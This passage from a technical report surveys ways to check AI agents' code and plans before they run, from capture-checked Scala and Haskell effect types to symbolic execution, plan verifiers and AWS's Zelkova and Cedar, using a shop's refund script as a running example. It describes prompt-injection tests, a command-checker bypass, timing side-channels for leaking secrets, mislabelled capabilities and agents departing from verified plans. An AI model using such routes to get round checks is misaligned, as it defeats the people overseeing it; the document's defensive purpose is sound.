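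Now suppose the agent adds a line to the loop that saves each customer's address:

```scala
    files.write("refunded.txt", charge.customerEmail)
    // error: files is not in {charges, refunds, mail}
```

The compiler finds that the script uses four capabilities, but the signature allows only three. It rejects the script, and no refund goes out. The agent can't get around this by moving the line into a separate function, because that function's type would include `files`.

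The notation is short enough to be practical. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) describes adding capture checking to Scala's collections library, which has about 30,000 lines. Doing so changed fewer than 5 percent of the lines, and almost 90 percent of the function signatures did not change.

The signature doesn't show the limits of 200 euros and 500 refunds. It also allows the script to email the entire list of charges to a stranger, since the script may both read charges and send email. To prevent that, the shop has to control where the data goes.

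### How TACIT checks an agent's code

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a system in which the compiler checks an agent's Scala code before any of it runs. Code that passes can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library. The agent may write more code after seeing the result, so a reviewer can't read the whole plan in advance, but every piece of code has to pass the same check.

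To protect secret data, the library puts it in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can work on the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only *pure* functions, meaning those with an empty capture set:

```scala
secret.map(text => text.length)                     // accepted
secret.map(text => files.write("copy.txt", text))   // rejected
```

The first function computes the length of the text, and the result stays in a wrapper. The second uses `files`, so it isn't pure. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the contents. For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a secret report, the agent can send the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model and get a wrapped summary back.

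A call to `requestFileSystem("/reports")` gives one block of code access to that folder. The library refuses any path outside the folder during the run, and the compiler ensures that access ends with the block. If an agent has the block return a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects the code, because the function's type would have to mention a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. The agent also can't request access to a folder inside `map`, because the request isn't pure. Access to commands and network hosts works in much the same way, with a list of permitted names for each block.

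These guarantees hold only if code can't hide the capabilities it uses. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in *safe mode*, which forbids reflection, unchecked type conversions and annotations that switch off checks. Code in safe mode can use global objects and functions only if they are safe too. The trick of building the name `delete_all` while the script runs would fail in this mode. Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, because even a division by zero causes one, so TACIT turns them into ordinary values that indicate a failure.

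### What the tests of TACIT found

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents would reveal secrets such as passwords and keys from a software project. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain secrets, making 131 trials. They ran two models through all the trials, both with and without the wrapper.

With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. Most leaks came from users' requests rather than injections. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them.

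The perfect score is expected from this design, since the agent never receives the unwrapped text. The wrapper also did not stop the agents from working, which is a more informative result. Sonnet completed 99 percent of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83 percent without it. The lower score was partly because Sonnet sometimes paused to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time. MiniMax completed 90 percent with the wrapper and 88 percent without it.

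The researchers also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub:

| Model and tasks | Tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
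| DeepSeek V3.2, retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |

Models were trained on little Scala with capture sets, but they rarely had trouble writing it. On τ²-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of code snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the tasks, and usually only one. A common mistake was writing "$50" in a string where Scala requires "$$50".

In the τ²-bench tests, however, the agents could use every tool for their set of tasks, so the scores show that models can write the language but not how much a narrow signature would hinder them. Results on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, were more mixed. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks, while the restricted-Python system CaMeL completed 81 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the travel tasks, TACIT completed 64 percent and CaMeL 1 percent.

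### The expected type as the policy

In TACIT, most of the policy is in the library. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) puts the policy in the type of the answer the agent must give. Its system, ELBA, uses Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows whether it has effects. A developer's program calls the function `agent` with a request, and the agent must reply with Haskell code of the type the program expects at that point. If the code has a different type, the compiler returns an error and the agent tries again.

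In the simplest example, a calculator expects a whole number, so its policy is just the type `Int`. If a user asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may write code that does both. But deleting files gives the code a type that includes input and output, which doesn't match `Int`, so the code never runs.

A second example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its code must have the type `BibIO`, which lets it search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to the file. Haskell's general function for writing files has another type, so the agent can't use it. The function that adds an entry accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create these. The agent can therefore sort and filter entries but can't add one it made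 up.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 computer science topics. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA, with the same model, made no such mistakes in 925 citations. The type ensures only that a paper's entry is genuine, not that the paper is relevant to the topic.

The shop could use the same technique for refunds. If `refund` accepts only values of type `Duplicate`, and only the shop's own search function can create them, an agent can't refund an ordinary charge by mistake or use an invented charge number. The shop would have to review the search function carefully, but only once, rather than for every script.

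### What stricter policies cost

ELBA can also control where data goes, using an existing Haskell library that attaches information-flow labels. Once an agent has read untrusted data, it can no longer take actions that the data's source isn't allowed to influence. The library checks most of these rules at run time, so a plan can compile and still stop partway through.

Zhou and colleagues tested the policy on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. All four models resisted every ordinary attack, even without it. To find out what would happen if an attack did succeed, the researchers replaced the instructions of the part of the agent that read the planted text with the text itself. They did this in 735 runs per model, with and without the policy. With it, the system resisted all 735 forced injections for every model. The table shows the other results, each out of 735:

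| Model | Injections resisted, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The policy reduced the share of tasks completed by 23 to 33 percentage points. Even without attacks, the models completed only 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy, compared with 14 to 18 without it. SPA's labels caused a similar drop of 24 points.

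The drawbacks seem to come from the rules about data, not from the typed language. ELBA needed an average of only 0.13 retries per run and gave up on writing valid code in 7 of 2,688 runs. So a signature that lists the refund script's three capabilities should cause the shop little trouble, provided the list includes everything the task needs. The rules about data are worth using mainly where a successful attack would do a lot of damage.

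### Permissions for a whole program

Many systems set permissions for a whole running program instead. Deno, which runs JavaScript, gives a program no access to files or the network unless the user allows it at the start:

```
deno run --allow-net=payments.example.com refund.js
```

This command lets the script contact the shop's payment service but not write files. It works with existing JavaScript and needs no special types. But if the service offers both `refund` and `delete_all` at that address, the script can use either. The permission normally also applies to every library the script imports.

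WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, comes closer to capabilities. A WebAssembly module can affect the outside world only through functions that the surrounding program supplies, and the module lists the functions it needs. A checker can read this list before the module runs, much like a signature. The shop could supply only `list_charges`, `refund` and `send_email`. However, the list covers the whole module, so it can't show that the duplicate search has no effects.

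Some systems use the word "capability" for permissions much broader than a true capability, which can cover a single file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (2016), a summary of a 2003 paper by Miller and two colleagues, gives the example of `CAP_CHOWN`, a setting that lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer.

Permissions for a whole program also aren't enough to separate harmless uses of data from leaks. For example, an agent may need permission both to read a private file and to contact its language model, and it can then send the file to the model without exceeding those permissions. Odersky and colleagues still recommend using a sandbox as well as types, because the sandbox can limit the damage if the compiler or the library has a bug.

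Rules that match the text of commands are weaker than effect types or capabilities. Zhou and colleagues describe a bug from March 2026 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When an agent joined several commands with `&&`, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. Even without such bugs, a rule that blocks one command from reading a file may not stop a short Python program from reading it.

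### What the signature leaves out

The refund script would have the same signature if it mistakenly refunded instalments or every charge in November. Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT doesn't prevent such mistakes. A type such as `Duplicate` helps only if the function that creates it defines duplicates correctly. The signature also doesn't show whether the script sends each email before or after the refund.

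If a plan may run an external command, its signature doesn't show what that command does. An example in TACIT's documentation permits `python`, which is as risky as the `run_python` tool. The shop should allow only narrow commands and run them in a sandbox.

Secrets can also leak through timing. An agent could pass the wrapper a pure function that finishes quickly if a customer owes money and slowly if not. The function has no effects, but anyone who measures how long it takes can learn whether the customer owes money. An agent could learn more by repeating this with other questions.

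Every guarantee in the signature also depends on the library the script calls. If the shop's `refund` function copies each customer's details to a log, the script does so too, although its signature declares no file access. Miller distinguished *permission*, what code can access directly, from *authority*, which includes everything it can cause through other code. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both. The signature shows the script's permissions, but its authority depends on how the shop wrote the tools.

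TACIT has a similar gap in its function for consulting the trusted model. The function is typed as pure, even though it sends text to another system. If that system kept the text and used it to answer later questions, secrets could leak. Programmers can also exempt library code from the checks by marking it as safe.

Pham and colleagues found that the signature of `Try` in Scala's standard library wrongly described its result as pure. `Try` catches exceptions and stores them as values, but a program can raise a stored exception again later, which is an effect. Xu and colleagues report that earlier versions of capture checking also had flaws. They have since published a computer-checked proof for the core of a new version, but the proof covers a mathematical model, not the full compiler.

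### Who writes the signature, and who reads it

If the agent writes both the script and its signature, it can add `files` to the capture set. The compiler will then accept the line that writes a file, because it checks whether the script matches its signature, not whether the task needs file access. The signature is still useful as a request, since a person can see at once that a refund plan includes file access.

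For routine tasks, the shop should write the signature before the agent sees any data and require every script to fit it. If a script needs more than the signature allows, a person can decide about that one addition. The agent shouldn't choose the names in the signature, because a name can hide what an object does. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a logger writes to both a file and the console, but a capture set can list it as `logger`. An agent could likewise build an object that sends email and writes files, and call it `mail`. If the signature is outside the agent's code, its names refer to the shop's own objects.

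Setting this up takes some work. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, and the descriptions of the airline and retail tools took a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents can help write such descriptions for people to review before use. A mistake in a description affects every later plan, so reviewing them deserves more time than reviewing a single script.

Odersky and colleagues consider the notation readable, but they did not test it on readers. The shop's head of customer service would probably understand little of `() ->{charges, refunds, mail} Unit`. An ordinary program could turn it into a sentence: "This plan can read charges, make refunds and send emails, and can use no other tools." Unlike a translation of the whole script, this sentence doesn't get longer as the script does.

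For some plans, a reviewer can rely on the signature alone. If a plan may only read charges and show an employee the total, the worst it can do is waste time or show a wrong number. For the refund script, the signature rules out hidden file writes and calls to `delete_all`, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them, but somebody still has to read the lines that decide who gets money.

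## Analysing the script without running it: abstract interpretation and symbolic execution

A signature shows that the refund script may call `refund`, but not which amounts it may pass. Two techniques from the 1970s can determine those amounts from the script's text. *Abstract interpretation* covers all inputs at once using rough descriptions of the values, while *symbolic execution* follows one path at a time using exact formulas.

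### Abstract interpretation with intervals

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation in a 1977 paper. An analyser goes through a program much as an interpreter would, but each variable holds a description of every number it could be instead of a single number such as 39. A simple description is an interval, like the ranges the eBPF verifier tracks.

The analyser can't determine what charges the payment service will return, so `charge.amount` could at first be any number. After the test `if charge.amount <= 200`, it is at most 200, so no refund can exceed the shop's limit. But the interval has no lower bound, so the script could call `refund` with −50. Depending on how the shop wrote the tool, this call might fail or take 50 euros from the customer. Such a call could easily happen if the payment service lists earlier refunds as negative charges, because the script would then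 count two equal refunds on one order as a duplicate. Changing the test to `if 0 <= charge.amount <= 200` narrows the interval to [0, 200].

To bound the total, the analyser can add a variable `paid`, which starts at 0 and grows with each refund. After one pass of the loop it lies in [0, 200], after two in [0, 400], and so on. Some loops run billions of times, so analysers usually stop after a few passes and replace a growing bound with infinity. This step, called *widening*, ensures that the analysis ends, but here it leaves the total with no upper bound. If the analysis also includes the loop's limit of 500 passes, it can multiply that by 200 and show that the script pays out between 0 and 100,000 euros.

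Precision also gets lost where branches meet. Suppose orders of up to 150 euros carry a delivery fee of 10 euros, which the script should refund too:

```python
if 0 <= charge.amount <= 200:
    if charge.amount <= 150:
        delivery = 10
    else:
        delivery = 0
    refund(charge_id=charge.id, amount=charge.amount + delivery)
```

The largest possible refund is 200 euros, because only the smaller orders have a fee. But after the inner `if`, the analyser merges the two branches. It records that the amount is in [0, 200] and the fee in [0, 10], but not which fee goes with which amount. It therefore computes a maximum refund of 210 euros and raises a false alarm.

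Every sound checker raises some false alarms, but the agent can avoid this one by computing the sum inside each branch. The analyser then merges [10, 160] with a range that ends at 200, and the script passes.

### Symbolic execution and SMT solvers

James King described symbolic execution in 1976. A symbolic execution tool runs the program with symbols in place of inputs and records the conditions that lead down each path. If *a* stands for the amount of a charge, the original script makes a refund on the path where *a* ≤ 200. To look for a refund outside the permitted range, the tool checks whether *a* can satisfy both this condition and "*a* < 0 or *a* > 200".

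An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once, can be used to answer such questions. If the constraints can all hold, the solver usually gives an example. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is widely used. According to *Getting Started with Z3*, several common software constructs translate directly into the kinds of formula it supports. For the original script, a solver might return *a* = −1. Once the script also requires 0 ≤ *a*, the constraints contradict each other, so no charge can cause a forbidden refund.

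The delivery fee causes no false alarm here, because the tool checks each path separately. If *a* is at most 150, *a* + 10 can't exceed 200, and on the other path there is no fee.

The examples also help reviewers. Suppose the shop's rule is that no customer may receive more than 200 euros in total. The solver can return an example in which one customer has two duplicate charges of 150 euros each, so the script would refund 300 euros. A reviewer can understand this without following the code, and can test the script on the same two charges in a sandbox.

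The main difficulty is *path explosion*. Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so 20 branches give 1,048,576 paths. At one millisecond per path, checking them all would take about 17 minutes, and checking the paths from 40 branches would take about 35 years. The second loop of the refund script tests up to 500 charges, which gives up to 2⁵⁰⁰ paths, a number with 151 digits.

The tool can check the limit on single refunds without exploring all these paths. No pass of the loop affects the next, so one pass with an unknown charge stands for all 500. A limit per customer is harder to check because it depends on several passes together. Many tools then examine only the first few passes. This often finds mistakes, as with the two charges of 150 euros, but it can't prove that longer runs are safe.

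*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, lists two other main challenges: solving the constraints and modelling the program's surroundings, such as the services it calls. Complicated calculations produce constraints that a solver may never solve. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) uses a language model to write simplified versions of such calculations to help the solver. A tool can use an approximate version to search for bugs, but not to prove that there are none.

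### What such tools have found in real scripts

Shell scripts are a demanding test because a small mistake can do great damage. For example, if the variable `DIR` is empty, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes files starting from the root directory. The shell also expands variables and file patterns just before it runs a command, so the script's text often doesn't show which files the command will affect.

The CoLiS project applied symbolic execution to Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian's packages include 28,814 maintainer scripts, almost all in shell, which run with full administrator rights when someone installs, updates or removes a package. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues report checking scripts against Debian's own policy and finding more than 150 violations. Developers had already fixed over half of them when the paper appeared.

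CoLiS translates shell into a much smaller language before analysing it, and many shell features have no translation. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) reports that an earlier version of the project's interpreter passed only 8 of 161 tests of shell behaviour. Yet the analysis built on that interpreter had already found numerous bugs in Debian's scripts. A tool can be useful while covering only part of a language, as long as it reports the scripts it can't handle instead of approving them.

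More recent work looks at scripts that run alongside AI agents. GitHub Actions runs workflows automatically in response to events in a code repository, and some of these workflows now give a language model text from outsiders, such as a comment on a bug report. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents TaintAWI, an analyser that traces such text into the model's prompt and then into shell commands. TaintAWI made 519 reports, but only 462 when the researchers switched off its analysis of embedded scripts, so a checker that reads just the workflow file would miss some problems. When they switched off its recognition of protective conditions, the number of reports rose to 881, many of them presumably false alarms.

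The tool analysed 13,392 workflows at about 18 per second, which is fast enough to run on every change. But it isn't sound. It missed cases mainly because its lists of untrusted sources and dangerous commands were incomplete and its tracking of data through scripts was limited.

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes APSIS, which looks for mistakes in how developers connect agents and tools. One such mistake, a loop between an analysing agent and a verifying agent, cost 47,000 dollars. In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, APSIS found 84 percent of the faults, and 91 percent of its reports were right. It also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. These are good results for a tool that helps developers, but APSIS misses about one fault in six, so it would need other checks alongside it if it were used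 to decide which workflows may run.

Symbolic execution can find bugs that language models miss when reading code. In *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), an agent wrote conditions that Python functions should satisfy, and CrossHair, a symbolic executor, searched for inputs that broke them. Across 11 code repositories, they found 1,050 bugs, each with an input that reproduces it. The agent noticed 829 of them while writing the conditions, and CrossHair found the other 221. A frontier model that only inspected the code found more bugs than CrossHair, but CrossHair found 45 that neither the agent nor the inspecting model had noticed.

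CrossHair also depended on the agent. The researchers could compare 212 of the bugs CrossHair found, and 110 of those were in functions that ran only because the agent had built substitutes for their environment.

### Checking plans that agents write

The same methods suit agents' plans, which are usually much shorter than the programs in these studies. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) gives an example close to the refund script. An agent's script uses a language model to read a message and work out half of a bill, then pays that amount. The analyser treats the model's answer as an unknown number, so it can report that the payment may exceed the limit and that the script never asks the user to confirm it. The paper argues that such a report helps an agent more than a failed test does, because an agent may fix only the case in the test.

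ClauZ3, an experimental open-source tool, applies this to Python. It executes an agent's script symbolically, lists every call that could have an effect together with the condition for reaching it, and uses Z3 to check the list. In one example, an agent may pay at most 500 dollars towards a card bill. Its script pays the balance or 500 dollars, whichever is less, and ClauZ3 proves that both branches stay within the limit.

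ClauZ3 distinguishes scripts it can refute from scripts it can't analyse. A script with a `while` loop falls into the second group even if it is harmless. ClauZ3 refuses to run either kind, but an agent needs to know the difference because it has to change what a refuted script does, whereas it may only need to rewrite an unsupported script to do the same thing with different code.

Other systems check plans written in a special language. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. Dafny, an automated verifier, checks that every tool call gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the company's policy. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. Where branches meet, Soteria joins their conditions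 with "or" instead of merging the ranges, so it would not confuse the delivery fees.

If a plan fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to eight more attempts. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the planner eventually produced a verified plan in 38 of 60 cases. With a library of verified procedures for common jobs such as cancellations, it did so in 65 of 68. A shop could likewise give its agents a verified procedure for refunds.

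However, Soteria gives the verified plan to a language model to carry out, and the model may depart from it. In a test on 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, agents broke the policy 13 times with unverified plans and 10 times with verified ones. Violations fell to zero only when a monitor also checked each call during the run. An interpreter that runs the plan as written would remove this source of error, though He and colleagues did not test one.

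### Meijer's "Guardians of the Agents"

Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) proposes a general procedure in which the model generates a complete plan and a verifier checks it before it runs. Meijer compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database executes them. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to keep commands and data apart. In Meijer's design, the plan is a JSON document with named steps, and it uses names to refer to results that don't exist yet. A request to summarise emails becomes a step that fetches them and stores the result as `emails_fetched`, a step that summarises `emails_fetched`, and a step that returns the summary. The plan is complete before the emails are fetched, so an email can't add a step to it.

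The model could still write a harmful plan, for example because a tool's description contains an attacker's instructions. Meijer therefore adds a rule that names a *source*, the result of fetching mail, and a *sink*, the body of an email to someone outside the company. The verifier labels the fetched emails and, as in SPA, anything the plan makes from them. If a labelled value reaches the sink, the verifier rejects the plan before any mail is fetched.

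A direct copy of Meijer's rule would reject the refund script, because the script puts data from the charge records into emails to people outside the shop. The shop needs a narrower rule that lets a customer's data go only to the address in the same record.

Meijer's second example concerns a tool called `delete_file`, which accepts a pattern such as `*.txt` for all text files. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The obvious postcondition is that neither file exists any more. A plan that deletes `*.txt` satisfies this postcondition but also deletes all the user's other text files. It is shorter than a plan that deletes the two files separately, so a model might well choose it.

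The missing part is a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the underlying *frame problem* in 1969. A description of what an action changes doesn't by itself imply that everything else stays the same. Meijer adds a condition to `delete_file` that files outside the pattern remain. The task also needs a condition that no file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` disappears, because otherwise deleting `*.txt` would still satisfy its postcondition. With both conditions, the verifier rejects `*.txt` and can accept the plan with two separate deletions.

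The shop's request has the same gap. "Every customer charged twice has received a refund" would be true even if the script refunded every charge in November, so the rule must also require that no other charge changes.

Guardians is an open-source implementation from a group of academics that includes Nada Amin of Harvard. According to ClauZ3's *Background And Related Work*, Guardians tracks data from sources to sinks, checks the order of tool calls, and uses Z3 to check conditions before and after each step. People write its policies in advance, whereas in ClauZ3 the agent proposes guarantees for its own script and the user decides whether they are strong enough.

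ClauZ3 deals with the frame problem by listing every possible effect of a script. Anything not on the list can't happen, provided the tools' descriptions are correct. But ClauZ3 can't yet express the rule that email text must not come from the user's inbox, as its *Guardians Synergies* explains. It can block an email to a stranger, but not one that sends private mail to a permitted address.

Meijer recommends checking an agent's program both before and during its run, since he doesn't expect to prove everything in advance. Java similarly checks a program's types before running it, then checks during the run that each list position the program uses exists.

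### Proof-carrying code

Finding a proof is much of the difficulty in these methods, but checking one is usually easy. George Necula used this difference in the 1990s in *proof-carrying code*. The writer of a program supplies a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program, so they don't have to trust the writer.

For the refund total, the useful hint is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that the script has paid between 0 and 200 × *k* euros after *k* passes. A checker first confirms that this is true at the start, when *k* and the total are both zero. It then confirms that the invariant stays true, because each pass adds at most 200 euros and raises *k* by one. Since *k* can't exceed 500, the total can't exceed 100,000 euros. An analyser that widened the range to infinity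 would have missed this bound, but an agent can write the invariant next to the loop. If the invariant is wrong, the check fails before the script pays any money.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Meijer, includes a small version in the proof language Lean. Its plans can read a file, delete a file or finish. The proof rules cover reading and finishing but not deleting, so nobody can construct a proof for a plan that deletes a file. If a plan reads a file, its proof must cover every text the file might contain. The interpreter runs a plan only if it has a proof. But the guarantee fails if the interpreter deletes a file when it should read one.

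Not all current tools for agents ask the agent for a proof. ClauZ3, for instance, searches for one itself each time.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof doesn't help if the rule is wrong, as when the shop limited each refund instead of each customer's total. Meijer's examples call the mail tool `fetch_mail` in one place and `fetch_email` in another, a small slip that in a real policy could leave the source unprotected and let the leak through.

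Language models often make such mistakes when they translate rules into formal languages. In a benchmark reported in Dantas and colleagues' survey, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Models have improved since, but in Soteria, where a model drafted the rules and people checked them, He and colleagues still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing their results. The work took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, with 24 to 41 rules per set. Soteria's perfect compliance was measured against these rules, so it doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down.

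The risk is greater when one model writes both the code and the specification. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a safety rule in English, and a model writes a Python function that enforces it, along with formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and has the verifier Nagini prove that it meets the conditions. During the run, the function approves or blocks each of the agent's actions, but VeriGuard does not verify the agent's plan itself.

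In a benchmark of attacks on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A simpler guard, in which a model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40 percent of their tasks with it, compared with 63 percent with VeriGuard. Formal verification may have contributed little to stopping the attacks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added verification.

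The proof does not cover two parts of VeriGuard. A model reads the agent's action and extracts the values for the guard, so it could pass on the wrong recipient. A model also writes the formal conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking them. If the model misunderstands the rule in the same way when writing both the function and the conditions, the two will agree, and Nagini will confirm a guard that protects against the wrong thing.

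One remedy is to compare two separate descriptions. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of agents, generates a list of checks and a model of how the tools and procedures should work. It translates both into formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for conflicts, such as a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks the procedure. This can expose a careless error in either description, but not a misunderstanding repeated in both.

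A person should therefore approve the rules, and can do so without knowing Python or reading formulas. The shop can run the checker on a few plans it knows are good or bad, including one that refunds every charge. It can also have a solver find the most extreme result that the rules allow. With at most 500 refunds of up to 200 euros each, the solver would find a run that pays 100,000 euros to a single customer. The head of customer service can see from this example that the rules need a limit per customer.

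## Checking the plan against access rules with automated reasoning

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has used SMT solvers to check rules for years, on a far larger scale than any tool that checks agents' plans. Its customers store files online in *buckets* and attach *access policies*, which list who may do what. One mistake in a policy can let anyone on the internet read private files. AWS now applies similar methods to the rules for agents' tool calls.

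### How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that analyses what an access policy means. Some AWS customers used to search their policies for suspicious patterns, such as an asterisk where a user's name should be. Such searches can miss problems because a policy's effect depends on how its statements interact.

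An AWS policy permits a request if at least one of its statements allows the request and none denies it. In one of the paper's examples, a university keeps exam papers in a bucket called `cs240`. Its policy lets anyone read everything in the bucket, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova describes a request by the person *p*, the action *a* and the file *r*, and translates the policy into a formula, here slightly simplified:

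```
(a = read AND r is in cs240)
AND NOT (p = student AND a = read AND r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy permits. The policy lets any stranger read the answers, though it may look careful because it keeps them from students.

To find such mistakes, an administrator writes a second policy that sets the outer limit, for example that only computers on the university's network may read the files. Zelkova then uses a solver to check whether any request satisfies the first policy's formula but not the second's. If none does, the first policy stays within the limit.

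AWS can check whether a bucket is open to the public in the same way, once it has defined "public". According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024), AWS collects the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted. If the policy permits anything outside this small set, AWS treats the policy as public.

The check can catch mistakes that are easy to overlook. Zelkova correctly reports that one sample policy lets anyone send messages, even though the policy seems to accept them from only one source. The policy's condition checks the source only if the request names one, so a request that names no source gets through.

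Wildcards such as `*` make these questions very hard in theory, but Zelkova answered 99 percent of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time. AWS reports that Zelkova's use grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives a similar current figure for one solver, cvc5, across several Amazon services. A single policy can need many calls, so the number of policies checked may be lower. The figures don't measure how many mistakes the checks prevented.

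Zelkova analyses policies, while a separate engine decides whether to allow each request. That engine makes a billion decisions per second, according to *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization*. In 2024 AWS replaced this engine with one it had built and verified in Dafny.

### Why it worked

The policy language has no loops or arithmetic, and its conditions mostly compare text, numbers and network addresses, so policies translate directly into formulas.

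Customers also needed help asking questions. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues report in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that users had to work out which criteria mattered to them and then express these as Zelkova queries, which took technical skill. By contrast, AWS promised in a blog post that with Zelkova "you no longer need to think about what questions to ask".

AWS therefore built IAM Access Analyzer, launched in December 2019, which reports who has access without needing a query. It starts with all possible requests as one group and divides that group only where the policy treats requests differently. It then produces a short list of statements, such as "anyone on network A has access", which together cover every permitted request. Users only have to judge whether they intended the access each statement describes.

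Backes, Berrueco and colleagues tested this on 165 of the more complex policies in a random sample of 1,387 that customers were using. Finding each statement took less than 430 milliseconds, except in one policy, where it took about 2.3 seconds. They measured speed and list length, but not whether users noticed more mistakes.

A concrete example of a forbidden request makes a failed check much easier to understand. Zelkova didn't yet return such examples in 2018, and Backes, Bolignano and colleagues listed them as future work. AWS's next policy language supported them from the start.

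### Cedar

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present an open-source policy language that AWS designed for analysis. If the shop allowed refunds of up to 150 euros without approval, its rule in Cedar might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount >= 0 &&
  (context.input.amount <= 150 || context.approved)
};
```

Here, `input` holds the arguments the agent passes to the tool. The value of `approved` has to come from the shop's own system, because otherwise the agent could approve its own refunds.

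Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Rules have no side effects or general loops, so evaluation always ends and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove key properties of the design, and found several bugs while writing the proofs. They found nearly two dozen more through random testing, which mainly compared the real program with the Lean model.

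According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. A `forbid` rule that refers to missing data therefore has no effect, and a `permit` rule may let the request through. Cedar's validator can find most such errors before anyone uses the rules.

Cedar's translation into formulas is sound and complete, so a comparison of two sets of rules produces no misses or false alarms. Rice's theorem rules this out for programs in general, but Cedar rules are much simpler than programs. A naive translation would still raise false alarms, such as a case where team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar doesn't allow. A formula that forbids such cycles among all possible teams could make a solver run forever. Cedar's compiler forbids them only among the teams and users that a rule refers to, which is enough to prevent these false alarms.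 In 2024 the proof of soundness and completeness existed on paper, and the Lean version was still in progress.

On two test applications, Cedar decided a typical request in 4 to 11 microseconds. Comparing whole sets of rules took 75 milliseconds on average. Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, and OpenFGA's developers had not optimised the tested version. For an agent, absolute speed matters more than these ratios. At 11 microseconds each, checking all 1,001 calls in a full refund run would take about 11 milliseconds, not counting the time to fetch data.

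### Where AgentCore checks an agent

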